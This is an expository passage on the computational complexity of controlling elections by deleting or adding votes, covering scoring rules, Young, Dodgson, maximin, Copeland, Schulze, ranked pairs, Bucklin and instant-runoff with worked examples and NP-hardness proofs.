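Suppose five votes each veto three of the alternatives p, w, x, y and z, and the vetoed sets are pwx, pxy, pyz, wxz and wyz. Every alternative then has three vetoes. Deleting one vote against p leaves p tied with two rivals. Deleting pwx and pyz leaves p with one veto and every rival with two, so p wins alone. Deleting pwx and pxy would fail because x would also drop to one veto and tie with p.

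Under 4-veto, each vote worth deleting vetoes p and three rivals. Lin builds elections in which p must lose q vetoes and each of 3q rivals can lose at most one, so the chair must again find an exact cover.

### Unequal points

The rule with scores 2, 1, …, 1, 0 is equivalent to giving 1 point for first place, −1 for last and 0 for everything in between. Deleting a vote that ranks a first and b last moves one point from a to b. The chair should begin with votes that rank p last, since deleting one improves p's position against everyone. After that, p's score is fixed, and the problem is to move surplus points from some rivals to others that have room for them. Each move takes one deletion and requires a suitable vote. A point may have to move in stages, from a to b and then from b to c. Finding the fewest moves is a minimum-cost flow problem, like routing goods through a network, and standard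 algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

Under 3, 1, …, 1, 0, deleting a vote takes two points from the alternative at the top and gives only one to the alternative at the bottom, relative to those in between. A deletion no longer just moves points from one rival to another, so this method fails. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove that the problem is NP-complete.

Generalized 2-veto needs a different argument. Suppose each vote takes 3 points from the alternative it ranks last and 2 from the one it ranks second to last. Deleting a vote that ranks p last gives back 3 points to p, but also 2 to the rival just above p. Deleting a vote that ranks p second to last gives back only 2 points to p but none to most rivals, so it is the better deletion against some of them.

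The advantage disappears when the chair deletes several votes. Deleting two votes that rank p last, with different rivals just above it, returns 6 points to p and at most 2 to any rival, so p gains at least 4 points on every rival. Deleting two votes that rank p second to last gains p at most 4 points on any rival. The chair therefore needs to consider only two kinds of solution. Either at most one of the deleted votes ranks p second to last, or the remaining votes that rank p last all have the same rival just above p. In each case the chair can try all the exceptions, because there are few of them, and complete the solution greedily. For other values of α and β, there may be more exceptions, but their number doesn't grow with the size of the election.

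### Borda

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove hardness for all pure scoring rules, including Borda, in which third place is worth more than fourth-from-last place. Their proof compares third place with the position two-thirds of the way down the ballot. If third place is worth more, each of the top three places is worth more than every place in a large block below, and the rule can imitate 3-approval. If the two are worth the same, each of the bottom four places is worth less than every place in a large block above, and the rule can imitate 4-veto.

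The only rules this argument doesn't cover give the same score to every position except, at most, the first two and the last three. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor work through those rules case by case and identify all the ones under which the fewest deletions can be found quickly.

Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, give a proof for Borda alone, under the unique-winner convention. They start from dominating set, another standard NP-complete problem. Given a graph with N vertices and a number k, the problem is to decide whether there are k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them.

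In their election, each vertex of the graph is an alternative and has its own vote. Vertex u's vote ranks u and its neighbours above p, and the other vertices below p. Fillers put u and its neighbours more than N²k² points above p, but the other vertices only between Nk and Nk + N points below it. Padding votes then give every vertex the same total score as p.

Deleting the vote of u gives p a large gain on u and its neighbours but a small loss on the other vertices. If the chair deletes the votes of a dominating set, p makes at least one large gain on each vertex, which outweighs its small losses from the other deletions. If the deleted votes leave some vertex undominated, p makes no large gain on that vertex and ends up behind it.

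The proof also has to show that deleting padding votes doesn't help. Zhou and her colleagues add an alternative that is tied with p and ranks above p only in the vertices' votes, so the chair must delete at least one of those votes. That deletion makes p lose more than Nk points relative to every vertex outside u's neighbourhood. Deleting a padding vote recovers at most N + 1 points, so the remaining k − 1 deletions can't make up the loss.

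### Adding votes instead

A chair who adds votes chooses them from a list of unregistered votes, while all registered votes stay in the election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved a dichotomy for this problem too in 2014. The problem is easy under t-approval up to t = 3, under t-veto up to t = 2, under rules that give points only to the top two places, and under 2, 1, …, 1, 0. It is NP-complete under every other pure rule.

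This list mirrors the one for deletion because deleting a vote has the same effect as adding the reversed ranking under a rule with reversed and negated scores. For example, deleting a vote that vetoes p, x and y raises those three alternatives by one point relative to all the others. Adding a vote that approves the same three does the same under 3-approval.

For the approval and veto families, it is enough to count how many rivals each useful vote affects:

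| Action and rule | Rivals affected by a useful vote | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting, t-approval | t | t ≤ 2 | t ≥ 3 |
| Deleting, t-veto | t − 1 | t ≤ 3 | t ≥ 4 |
| Adding, t-approval | t − 1 | t ≤ 3 | t ≥ 4 |
| Adding, t-veto | t | t ≤ 2 | t ≥ 3 |

The deletion problem is easy when a vote worth deleting affects at most two rivals and, if it affects two, affects them equally. With scores 2, 1, 0, …, 0, a vote worth deleting gives points to only two rivals, but it gives one of them twice as many as the other, and the problem is hard. The problem of adding votes is easy under the same rule.

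### Votes the chair must not want to delete

Although the two lists match, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor found hardness more difficult to prove for deletion. In a proof about adding votes, the registered votes can be chosen to give the alternatives any scores required, because the chair can't remove them. In a deletion problem, the chair can delete any vote, including those included only to set up the scores, so those votes must be designed to be unattractive to delete.

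Hemaspaandra and Schnoor first consider a version of deletion in which some votes are protected. This version is equivalent to adding votes under the mirror-image rule, so the 2014 dichotomy shows when it is hard. They then replace the protected votes with ordinary ones that the chair has no reason to delete. They found no single way to do this for every rule, so the proof has many cases.

Sometimes it is enough to rank p near the top of the padding votes. For other rules, deleting a padding vote must force a chain of further deletions. Take the scores 3, 2, …, 2, 0, where first place is worth one point more than a middle place and last place two points less. Suppose a padding vote ranks a dummy alternative d₁ last, and d₁ already has as many points as it can have without stopping p from winning. Deleting that vote gives d₁ two more points relative to the alternatives in middle places, and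 the chair can remove them only by deleting two votes that rank d₁ first. Those votes rank another dummy, d₂, last, so d₂ gains four points and the chair has to delete four more votes. The next step takes eight. Because the number of deletions doubles at each step, the proof needs only a few dummies to make the chain exceed any budget.

Protecting some votes thus makes the proofs easier. Unless P = NP, it does not change the set of pure scoring rules for which the fewest deletions are easy to find.

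## How many votes must go before an alternative beats every rival head to head?

To elect an alternative under the Condorcet rule, the chair must delete enough votes to give it a majority against every rival. Many elections have no Condorcet winner. For these, H. P. Young (1977) proposed in *Extending Condorcet's Rule* that the winner be the alternative that needs the fewest deletions to become one. A Condorcet winner needs no deletions, so it also wins under Young's rule.

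This rule doesn't actually delete anyone's vote. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) explain in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* that Young looked for the largest group of voters that has a Condorcet winner and took that winner as the best guess at what the whole electorate wants. A small deletion number therefore counts in an alternative's favor, because it means the alternative is close to being a consensus choice. For a chair interfering in an election under the Condorcet rule, the same small number means that the alternative is easy to elect by deleting votes.

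### One inequality for each rival

Let p be the alternative in question. For each vote i, let xᵢ be 1 if the chair deletes the vote and 0 if the chair keeps it. For each rival r, let wᵢ(r) be 1 if vote i ranks p above r and −1 if it ranks r above p. The deletion number of p is the smallest possible value of

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

such that, for every rival r,

(1 − x₁)w₁(r) + (1 − x₂)w₂(r) + … + (1 − xₙ)wₙ(r) ≥ 1.

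The left side of the inequality is p's pairwise margin over r among the votes that remain. Deleting every vote would make this margin 0, so the inequalities already ensure that at least one vote is left.

A small change to the nine-vote election used earlier produces a majority cycle. There, b was the Condorcet winner. Suppose the last two voters swap a and b:

| Number of votes | Ranking | Number kept |
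|---|---|---|
| 4 | a over b over c | u |
| 3 | b over c over a | v |
| 2 | c over a over b | w |

Now a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Since identical votes are interchangeable, the chair only has to choose how many of each kind to keep.

| To elect | Contest it was winning | Contest it was losing | Most votes kept | Deletion number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | u − v + w ≥ 1 | u − v − w ≥ 1 | 7 | 2 |
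| b | u + v − w ≥ 1 | v − u − w ≥ 1 | 5 | 4 |
| c | v + w − u ≥ 1 | w − u − v ≥ 1 | 3 | 6 |

In each row, the second inequality implies the first, so the chair only has to reverse one defeat. To elect a, for example, the chair keeps all four votes that rank a first and any three of the other five. Young's rule elects a because a has the smallest deletion number. Condorcet had proposed that when three alternatives form a cycle, the smallest of the three majorities should be discarded. Here the smallest is c's majority over a, so a wins. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) points out that Young's rule and several others agree with Condorcet's proposal for three alternatives.

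These deletion numbers are for the Condorcet rule. Under Young's rule, the chair may need fewer deletions, because b only has to be closer than a and c to being a Condorcet winner. Deleting two of the four votes that rank a first is enough. After that, b is two deletions away from being the Condorcet winner, while a and c are each four away.

### When the inequalities conflict

A deletion changes each pairwise margin by one, so p's deletion number is always at least one more than the margin of its worst defeat. In the cycle above it is exactly one more. With more alternatives, it can be far larger, as in a five-voter election from Covey and Homan (2018), in *Efficient, deterministic voting rules that approximate Dodgson and Young scores*:

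| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over c over d over e |
| 2 | d over a over e over c over b |
| 1 | c over e over b over d over a |

Alternative d loses to both b and c by 3 to 2. The first two voters prefer both rivals to d, so deleting their votes reverses both defeats. The deletion number of d is therefore 2.

Alternative b loses to a by 4 to 1, so for b to beat a, the chair would have to delete all four voters who prefer a. The only remaining voter prefers c to b, so no set of deletions works and b's deletion number is infinite. For every rival, at least one ballot ranks b higher, so each inequality can be satisfied on its own, but the inequalities for a and c cannot be satisfied together.

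### Why the number is hard to compute

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued in 1992 that this problem is hard, but their proof used voters who were indifferent between some alternatives, which their model did not allow. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, noticed this mismatch and proved the result for strict rankings.

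Their proof, like the one for 3-approval, starts from exact cover by 3-sets. The instance has 3q elements and T triples, and we can assume that q is at least 3 and T is at least q, since the other cases are easy.

The alternatives are the 3q elements, the alternative p that the chair wants to elect, and one strong rival, r. The votes are:

| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| T − 1 | all elements, then p, then r |
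| T − q + 2 | p, then r, then all elements |
| 1 for each triple | r, then the elements outside the triple, then p, then the triple |
| 1 for each triple | r, then the triple, then p, then the elements outside the triple |

The third row contains the triple votes, and the fourth row contains the balancing votes. For each triple, the triple vote and the balancing vote cancel out in every contest between p and an element.

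1. All 2T triple votes and balancing votes rank r above p, and the other 2T − q + 1 votes rank p above r. So p trails r by q − 1. To get ahead with at most q deletions, the chair must delete exactly q votes, all of them triple votes or balancing votes.
2. Every element leads p by q − 3. Suppose j of the q deleted votes rank p above a particular element. Then p's margin over that element becomes −(q − 3) + (q − j) − j = 3 − 2j. This is positive only if j is 0 or 1, so each element can be below p in at most one deleted vote.
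3. A balancing vote has 3q − 3 elements below p. If the chair deletes one, only three elements are left to appear below p in the other deleted votes. Every other vote the chair could delete has at least three elements below p, so there is room for only one more. But the chair has to delete at least three votes in total, so none of them can be a balancing vote.
4. The chair must therefore delete q triple votes in which no element appears below p twice. The q triples contain 3q different elements, which makes them an exact cover.

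Conversely, if there is an exact cover, deleting its q triple votes puts p one vote ahead of r and of every element. So the deletion number is q if an exact cover exists and larger if not.

For example, let the elements be a to i, and the triples abc, def, ghi and adg. Here q is 3 and T is 4, so there are 14 votes. Initially r beats p by 8 to 6, and p ties with every element at 7 to 7. If the chair deletes the votes for abc, def and ghi, p beats r and every element by 6 to 5. If the chair deletes the vote for adg instead of the one for ghi, p still beats r but loses to a by 6 to 5, because two of the deleted votes ranked p above a.

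Under 3-approval, deleting a triple's vote helps p against the three elements in that triple. When p must beat every rival head to head, the same deletion hurts p against those three and helps it against all the others. The chair therefore has to choose deletions so that no element benefits twice.

### Who wins under Young's rule?

If k deletions can make c the Condorcet winner, a list of those k votes proves it. To prove that c wins under Young's rule, one must also show that no rival has a smaller deletion number. That means ruling out every smaller set of deletions for every rival, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of this in general.

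Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, proved that the winner problem is complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with parallel access to an NP oracle. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers any yes-or-no question in NP, and "parallel" means that the algorithm must write down all its questions before it sees any answers. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

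Young's winner problem belongs to this class. For every alternative and every k below n, the algorithm queries whether k deletions are enough to make that alternative the Condorcet winner. The answers give every alternative's deletion number, and the algorithm then checks whether c's is the smallest.

The class stays the same if the algorithm makes its queries one at a time but is limited to a logarithmic number of them, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019) note in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*. For Young's rule, the algorithm can first use binary search to find the smallest k for which k deletions are enough to make at least one alternative the Condorcet winner. One more query settles whether c can win with that many deletions. With a million votes, this takes 21 queries in total.

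The harder part is to show that every problem in the class translates into Young's winner problem. Rothe and colleagues start from two families of sets and the question of whether the first contains at least as many pairwise disjoint sets as the second. Their election has two main alternatives, c and d, one for each family. In c's half of the election, the elements of the sets are alternatives, and there is one extra rival, a. The votes that matter for c are of these kinds:

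- For each set, one vote ranks the set's elements and a above c, and the other elements below c.
- Two votes rank c first.
- The remaining votes rank all the elements above c, but c above a.

Suppose the chair keeps s votes of the first kind. To beat a, c needs at least s + 1 votes of the other two kinds. If the chair keeps exactly that many, including the two that rank c first, c's margin over an element that appears in j of the s sets is 3 − 2j, as in the previous proof. So no two of the s sets may share an element, and the chair keeps 2s + 1 votes in total. The votes in d's half don't help, because they rank a and all of these elements above c. The most votes the chair can keep for c is therefore twice the largest number of disjoint sets in the first family, plus one. The same holds for d and the second family, so comparing c with d amounts to comparing the largest number of disjoint sets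 in each family.

The other alternatives might still do better than both. To prevent this, Rothe and colleagues replace each of them with as many copies as there are votes, and rotate the order of the copies from one vote to the next. Each copy then ranks above the copy before it in only one vote, so it can become the Condorcet winner only if the chair deletes every other vote.

The class contains all of NP. Covey and Homan point out that if the winner problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most complexity theorists believe its levels are all different. But if P equals NP, both the winner and the deletion numbers are easy to compute.

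Computational hardness is usually considered an advantage in the study of control, because it may stop a chair from finding the best attack. But Young's rule requires the people counting the votes to do the same computation, so hardness is a drawback there because they may be unable to determine who won.

### Votes kept, votes deleted and tied contests

Covey and Homan note that Young's original definition counts the votes that remain and elects the alternative that keeps the most. With n votes, an alternative that needs k deletions keeps n − k, so counting deletions or remaining votes elects the same alternative. The choice does affect the relative error when an algorithm finds only an approximate answer. Suppose 10 deletions out of 1,000 votes are enough and an algorithm uses 20. It deletes twice as many votes as necessary, but it keeps 980 instead of 990, an error of about 1%.

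The choice between strict and weak majorities matters more. Rothe and colleagues require the winner to beat every rival. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019), in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, use "Young" for a version that also allows ties and "strongYoung" for the strict version. In the nine-vote cycle, allowing ties reduces the deletion numbers from 2, 4 and 6 to 1, 3 and 5, and *a* still wins.

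The two versions can also elect different alternatives. Suppose one voter ranks x over p over y and another ranks y over p over x. Every contest is tied, so all three alternatives win under the weak version without any deletions. Under the strict version, x and y each need one deletion, but p can never win because it is second on both ballots.

When voters only approve or disapprove of each alternative, the one with the most approvals beats or ties every rival, so you can find a winner under the weak version by counting approvals. Yet Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that computing the deletion number of a losing alternative is still NP-hard. They turn a graph into an election in which each edge is an alternative and each vertex is a voter who approves the edges that meet there. One more voter approves only p. For p to beat or tie every edge, the chair can keep at most one of the two voters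 who approve each edge. The voters kept must therefore be vertices of which no two share an edge, and finding the largest such set is a standard NP-hard problem.

Under the strict version, even finding the winner is hard with these ballots. If every voter treats two alternatives alike, neither can beat the other, so neither can become the Condorcet winner, even if they have the most approvals. The winner may then be an alternative with fewer approvals, so the shortcut fails. Both versions become easy for strict rankings that are single-peaked, meaning they fit a common left-to-right order of the alternatives.

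### Counting swaps instead of deletions

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a similar rule in 1876. It also elects the alternative closest to being a Condorcet winner, but it measures the distance in swaps. One swap exchanges two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. For Covey and Homan's five-voter election, the two rules give these numbers:

| Alternative | Deletions needed (Young) | Swaps needed (Dodgson) |
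|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | Infinite | 4 |
| c | 4 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 2 |
| e | Infinite | 5 |

Alternative a loses only to d, by 3 to 2. Swapping a and d on one ballot that ranks d directly above a moves a vote from d to a, so a wins 3 to 2. Deleting that ballot only removes a vote from d, which leaves a 2–2 tie, so a needs two deletions to win. As a result, a wins alone under Dodgson's rule but ties with d under Young's.

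Dodgson's score is always finite, since enough swaps can move any alternative to the top of every ballot. A swap leaves the rest of the ballot unchanged, whereas a deletion removes the whole ballot, including any support for the alternative the chair wants to elect. Young's rule, however, ignores how far an alternative is below its rivals on a ballot, so deleting a vote that ranks p last counts the same as deleting one that ranks p second.

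Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe had proved in 1997 that the winner problem for Dodgson's rule is complete for the same complexity class as Young's. Under both rules, replacing every ballot with the same number of copies can change the winner. Rothe and colleagues cite an example by Peter Fishburn with seven voters and eight alternatives for Dodgson's rule, and one with 37 voters and five alternatives for Young's.

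Part of the reason is that scores don't grow in proportion to the number of ballots. If p trails its only rival by 3 votes, it needs 4 deletions. With ten copies of every ballot, it trails by 30 and needs 31, or 3.1 per copy. Fishburn suggested using the limit of this average as the number of copies grows, which is 3 here. In effect, the chair may then delete a fraction of a vote, so each xᵢ in the inequalities can take any value between 0 and 1. Young had already shown that linear programming finds the winner of this version, and linear programming takes only polynomial time. The original rule is hard because the chair must delete each vote entirely or not at all.

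## What happens under rules with eliminations or pairwise contests?

The Condorcet rule elects nobody when majorities form a cycle, but several other rules based on head-to-head contests always elect at least one alternative. Under these other rules, it is usually NP-hard to stop an alternative from winning by deleting votes, just as it is to make one win. The results differ again for rules that eliminate alternatives one by one or count lower preferences until some alternative has a majority.

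### Six rules and one election

Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, use this election as an example:

| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a over c over b over d |
| 2 | d over a over c over b |
| 3 | d over c over a over b |
| 2 | b over d over a over c |

Alternative a beats b by 9 to 2 and c by 8 to 3, and c beats b by 9 to 2. Alternative d beats both a and c by 7 to 4 but loses to b by 6 to 5, so there is no Condorcet winner. Six rules resolve the election as follows:

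- Maximin scores each alternative by the number of votes it gets in its worst head-to-head contest. The scores are 4 for a, 2 for b, 3 for c and 5 for d, so d wins.
- Copeland gives one point for each head-to-head win and a fixed amount between 0 and 1, often ½, for each tie. Here a and d share the win with two points each.
- Schulze looks at chains of head-to-head wins. A chain is as strong as the smallest margin in it, and x wins if, for every rival y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x. Every chain to d goes through b's one-vote win, while d has a chain of strength 3 to each rival, so d wins.
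- Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head wins from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The winner is the alternative with no kept defeat. The rule discards only b's win over d, so d wins.
- Bucklin counts how many votes rank each alternative first, then in the top two, then in the top three, and stops when some alternative has a majority. The alternative with the most votes at that stage wins. Here c and d share the win, with 7 votes each in the top two.
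- Instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next alternative on each ballot. It eliminates c and then b, and d beats a by 7 to 4.

For the first five rules, researchers have determined how hard it is to find the fewest deletions. Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues (2012) did so for Bucklin in *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*.

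| Rule | Electing an alternative | Stopping an alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | NP-hard | NP-hard | *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* |
| Copeland, whatever a tie is worth | NP-hard | NP-hard | *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* |
| Schulze | NP-hard | NP-hard | Maushagen and colleagues, crediting Parkes and Xia (2012) |
| Ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard | Maushagen and colleagues, crediting Parkes and Xia (2012) |
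| Bucklin | NP-hard | Easy | Erdélyi and colleagues |

The ranked pairs results assume a fixed order for breaking ties between equal margins. If an alternative instead counts as a winner whenever some way of breaking ties elects it, even deciding whether a given alternative wins is NP-complete.

In 2024 Maushagen and colleagues also corrected an earlier proof about deleting alternatives, rather than votes, under Schulze. Menton and Singh had argued in 2013 that making an alternative win by deleting others is NP-complete. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample to their proof and repairs it, so the result stands. Menton and Singh accept the repair. The paper also restores a claim about deleting alternatives to stop another from winning, which Menton and Singh had made in 2012 and then withdrawn. It corrects no proof about ranked pairs and doesn't affect the results in the table.

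### Why maximin is hard even for the destructive goal

Both maximin proofs in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* reduce from exact cover by 3-sets. The destructive result is more surprising, because stopping an alternative from winning is easy under every scoring rule. As before, there are 3q elements and T triples, with q at least 3 and T at least q. The alternatives are the elements, the current winner d, and one serious rival, p.

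| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 for each triple | d, then the elements outside the triple, then p, then the triple |
| 1 for each triple | d, then the triple, then p, then the elements outside the triple |
| 1 | p, then d, then all elements |
| T − q | p, then all elements, then d |
| T − 1 | all elements, then p, then d |

The first row contains the triple votes and the second row the balancing votes. The maximin score of d is 2T, from its contest with p. The score of p is 2T − q, from its contest with d. No element scores more than 2T − q − 1, because only 2T − q − 1 votes rank it above d. The chair can delete at most q votes and wants to stop d from winning alone.

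1. A deletion lowers d's score by at most one and never raises anyone else's. After q deletions d still has at least 2T − q points, which is more than any element can have. Only p can catch up.
2. Since p is q points behind, each of the q deletions must cost d a point and p none. The score of d falls only when the chair deletes votes that rank d first, so all q deletions must come from the triple votes and balancing votes.
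3. For each element, 2T − q + 1 votes rank p above it, one more than p's score. So p can afford to lose one vote against each element but not two, and no element may be below p in two of the deleted votes.
4. As in the proof for the Condorcet rule, this rules out deleting a balancing vote, which has 3q − 3 elements below p.
5. The chair must therefore delete q triple votes in which no element appears below p twice. Their triples form an exact cover.

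Conversely, if an exact cover exists, deleting its q triple votes leaves d and p tied at 2T − q.

For example, let the elements be the numbers 1 to 9 and the triples be 123, 456, 789 and 147. There are 13 votes, and d leads p 8 to 5. Deleting the triple votes for 123, 456 and 789 lowers d to 5 and leaves p at 5. If the chair deletes the vote for 147 instead of the one for 789, d still falls to 5, but p loses two votes against element 1 and two against element 4. Its score therefore drops to 4, and d still wins.

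The constructive proof uses almost the same election. It adds one vote that ranks p first, then d, then the elements, and another that ranks the elements first, then p, then d. Deleting q votes can then make p the only winner exactly when an exact cover exists.

### A rival has to do well against everyone

The greedy destructive method for scoring rules compares d, the alternative meant to lose, with one rival at a time and ignores the other alternatives. This fails under maximin, because a rival's score also depends on its contests with the others. The chair can choose which rival should outscore d, but the deletions must then account for that rival's contests with every other alternative at once.

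The Condorcet rule avoids this problem because d stops winning once it fails to beat one rival, even if no other alternative wins. Under maximin, Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs, an alternative can lose a pairwise contest and still win the election, as d does above under three of the rules despite losing to b. To make such an alternative lose, the chair has to give another alternative good enough results in the pairwise contests.

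The hardness proof for Copeland needs only a small change to the election used for the Condorcet rule. In that election, a strong rival r beats every element by too much for q deletions to reverse any of those results. Removing one of the votes that rank p above r and r above the elements leaves p trailing r by q votes, so q deletions can at best produce a tie between them. If a tied contest is worth a full point, as in Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century rule, r always has the maximum score, and p can match it only by winning or tying every contest. The chair can arrange this with q deletions exactly when there is an exact cover. If a tie is worth less than a full point, the proof in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* uses a similar election with one extra alternative.

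Under Schulze, d wins alone unless some rival c has a chain to d at least as strong as d's strongest chain to c. To stop d from winning alone, the chair must weaken at least one link in every chain from d to c that is too strong, while keeping every link strong in some chain from c to d. Each deletion changes the margin of every contest by one, so a deletion that weakens one of d's chains may strengthen another. Because d's chains can run through many different alternatives, the number of conditions again grows with the number of alternatives.

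### Bucklin

Under Bucklin, the chair only has to compare two alternatives at a time. The alternative d fails to win alone exactly when there are a rival r and a number i such that, among the remaining votes:

- more than half rank r in their top i;
- at least as many rank r in their top i as rank d there;
- no more than half rank d in their top i − 1.

The first condition means the count stops at stage i or earlier. If it stops earlier, the third condition means d doesn't yet have a majority and so can't win. If it stops at stage i, the second condition means r has at least as many votes as d.

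For a given r and i, a vote's effect depends only on whether it ranks r in its top i and whether it ranks d in its top i − 1, in position i, or lower, so there are at most six kinds of vote. The chair can try every combination of how many votes of each kind to delete. With n votes there are at most (n + 1)⁶ combinations, which is polynomial in n, and the chair repeats the search for every rival and every i.

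This search is slow, but it shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Erdélyi and colleagues describe a more direct method for adding votes, which also goes through the stages and rivals in turn. They note that it adapts easily to deletion.

Electing an alternative under Bucklin remains hard because the winner must stay ahead of everyone. Erdélyi and colleagues reduce from dominating set, as in the proof for Borda. For a graph with N vertices, they build an election with 2N + k − 1 votes, in which N votes rank the favoured alternative w in position N + 1 and the other votes rank it last. A majority initially requires more than N votes, so w can win only if the chair lowers that threshold by deleting votes. Deleting k votes leaves 2N − 1, of which N is a majority.

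However, each vertex of the graph is also an alternative, which N votes rank in the top N + 1 positions, so it would now have a majority too. The chair has to take at least one of these votes away from every vertex. Each vote worth deleting has one vertex and its neighbours at the top, so the k deleted votes must correspond to a dominating set.

### Deleting voters who prefer the chair's favourite

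It seems natural for a chair who wants w to replace a as the winner to delete voters who prefer a to w. Under instant-runoff voting, this can be a poor strategy:

| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a over w over b |
| 31 | b over w over a |
| 20 | w over a over b |
| 9 | w over b over a |

Alternative w has the fewest first places, 29, so the rule eliminates it. Twenty of its votes pass to a and nine to b, and a wins by 60 to 40. Yet w is the Condorcet winner, since in pairwise contests it beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 69 to 31.

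The chair can make w win by deleting three votes that rank b first, w second and a third. This leaves b with 28 first places, so b is eliminated instead of w. The 28 votes pass to w, which beats a by 57 to 40. All three deleted voters preferred w to a, but their votes had kept b ahead of w, so w was eliminated. Electing w by deleting only votes that rank a first would take 12 deletions, because a must drop below w's 29 first places. Deleting only two of b's votes would leave b and w tied for last place, which is enough only if the tie-break eliminates b.

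Electing b takes 21 deletions, because 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a. But the chair can't delete just any 21 of those 60, because the deletions also affect the order of eliminations. Deleting 21 of a's first-place votes would leave a with 19, so the rule would eliminate a, and w would beat b by 48 to 31. Deleting all 20 votes that rank w first, a second and b third, plus one of a's first-place votes, elects b over a by 40 to 39.

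The three voters in the example would have done better by staying at home, because their votes made a, their last choice, win instead of w. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams called this the no-show paradox in 1983. It can't happen under a scoring rule. A vote that ranks x above y gives x at least as many points as y, so deleting it never helps x overtake y.

In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four alternatives and enough voters, the paradox affects every rule that always elects exactly one alternative and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. His proof needed 25 voters, which Brandt, Geist and Peters later reduced to 12. The theorem covers maximin, Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs, once they have a way of breaking ties.

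Under each of these rules, there are therefore elections in which the chair can change the winner from y to x by deleting a single vote that ranks x above y. Under approval voting, the chair can ignore every ballot that approves the chair's favourite when choosing which votes to delete. By Moulin's theorem, the chair cannot use a similar shortcut under these rules and consider only votes that rank the current winner above the favourite.

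### When the winner itself is hard to find

Under all six rules above, a list of deletions is easy to check, because the chair can delete those votes and count again. This isn't true of Young's rule, Dodgson's rule or John Kemeny's rule. Under Kemeny's rule, the winner is the alternative at the top of the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of alternatives the other way round. In the 11-vote election, the best ranking is d over a over c over b, with 21 disagreements. With many alternatives, there are far too many rankings to try them all.

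The winner problems for Kemeny's, Young's and Dodgson's rules are all complete for parallel access to an NP oracle. Under each rule, the control problem is at least as hard as the winner problem, because with a budget of zero deletions it amounts to deciding whether the chosen alternative already wins.

*Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues, 2018) shows that control under these rules is at most one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. That level, Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems for which an algorithm with an NP oracle can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the algorithm deletes the proposed votes and uses the oracle to find out who wins.

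For vote deletion, they prove only for Young's rule, in the version that allows tied contests and shared wins, that the problem is as hard as any at that level. The chair must delete votes so that, afterwards, p needs no more further deletions than any rival to beat or tie every other alternative. They conjecture that vote deletion is equally hard under Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules, for which they have proved the same hardness for adding alternatives.

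Such proofs are difficult partly because few simple Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are available to start from. Fitzsimmons and colleagues had to devise their own. In one, the task is to delete a limited number of vertices from a graph so that a given vertex belongs to some smallest set of vertices touching every edge.

A related question about Kemeny's rule was also still open in 2021. The chair's goal is a particular ranking rather than a winner, and that ranking must have the fewest disagreements with the votes. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that one version of this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the chair deletes alternatives, but offers only a conjecture for deleting votes.

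## Can a nearly smallest set of deletions be found quickly?

If 50 deletions are enough to elect an alternative and a fast algorithm finds a set of 60 that also works, the difficulty of finding the 50 does not protect the election. How close a fast algorithm can get to the minimum depends on the voting rule. Under approval voting, it can always get within a modest factor, but under the Condorcet rule, no fast algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP.

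An algorithm has approximation factor f if it finds a successful set of deletions at most f times as large as the smallest one whenever the chair can succeed. Some NP-hard problems have algorithms with small factors. One example is finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. We can repeatedly pick an edge that no chosen vertex touches and choose both of its ends. Every solution contains at least one end of each picked edge, so the resulting set is at most twice as large as the smallest one.

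A referee asked Faliszewski and colleagues whether developing such algorithms for controlling elections is wise, since their users may not be "the good guys". They replied that refusing to look for these algorithms makes no more sense than hoping nobody can break a cryptosystem. Whoever chooses a voting rule needs to know which attacks it is vulnerable to.

### Approval voting as a covering problem

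To elect p under approval voting, the chair should delete only ballots that do not approve p. For each such ballot v, let xᵥ be 1 if the chair deletes it and 0 otherwise. Bui and colleagues write the chair's problem as follows. Minimise the sum of all the xᵥ such that, for every rival r with score(r) ≥ score(p),

the sum of xᵥ over the deletable ballots that approve r is at least score(r) − score(p) + 1.

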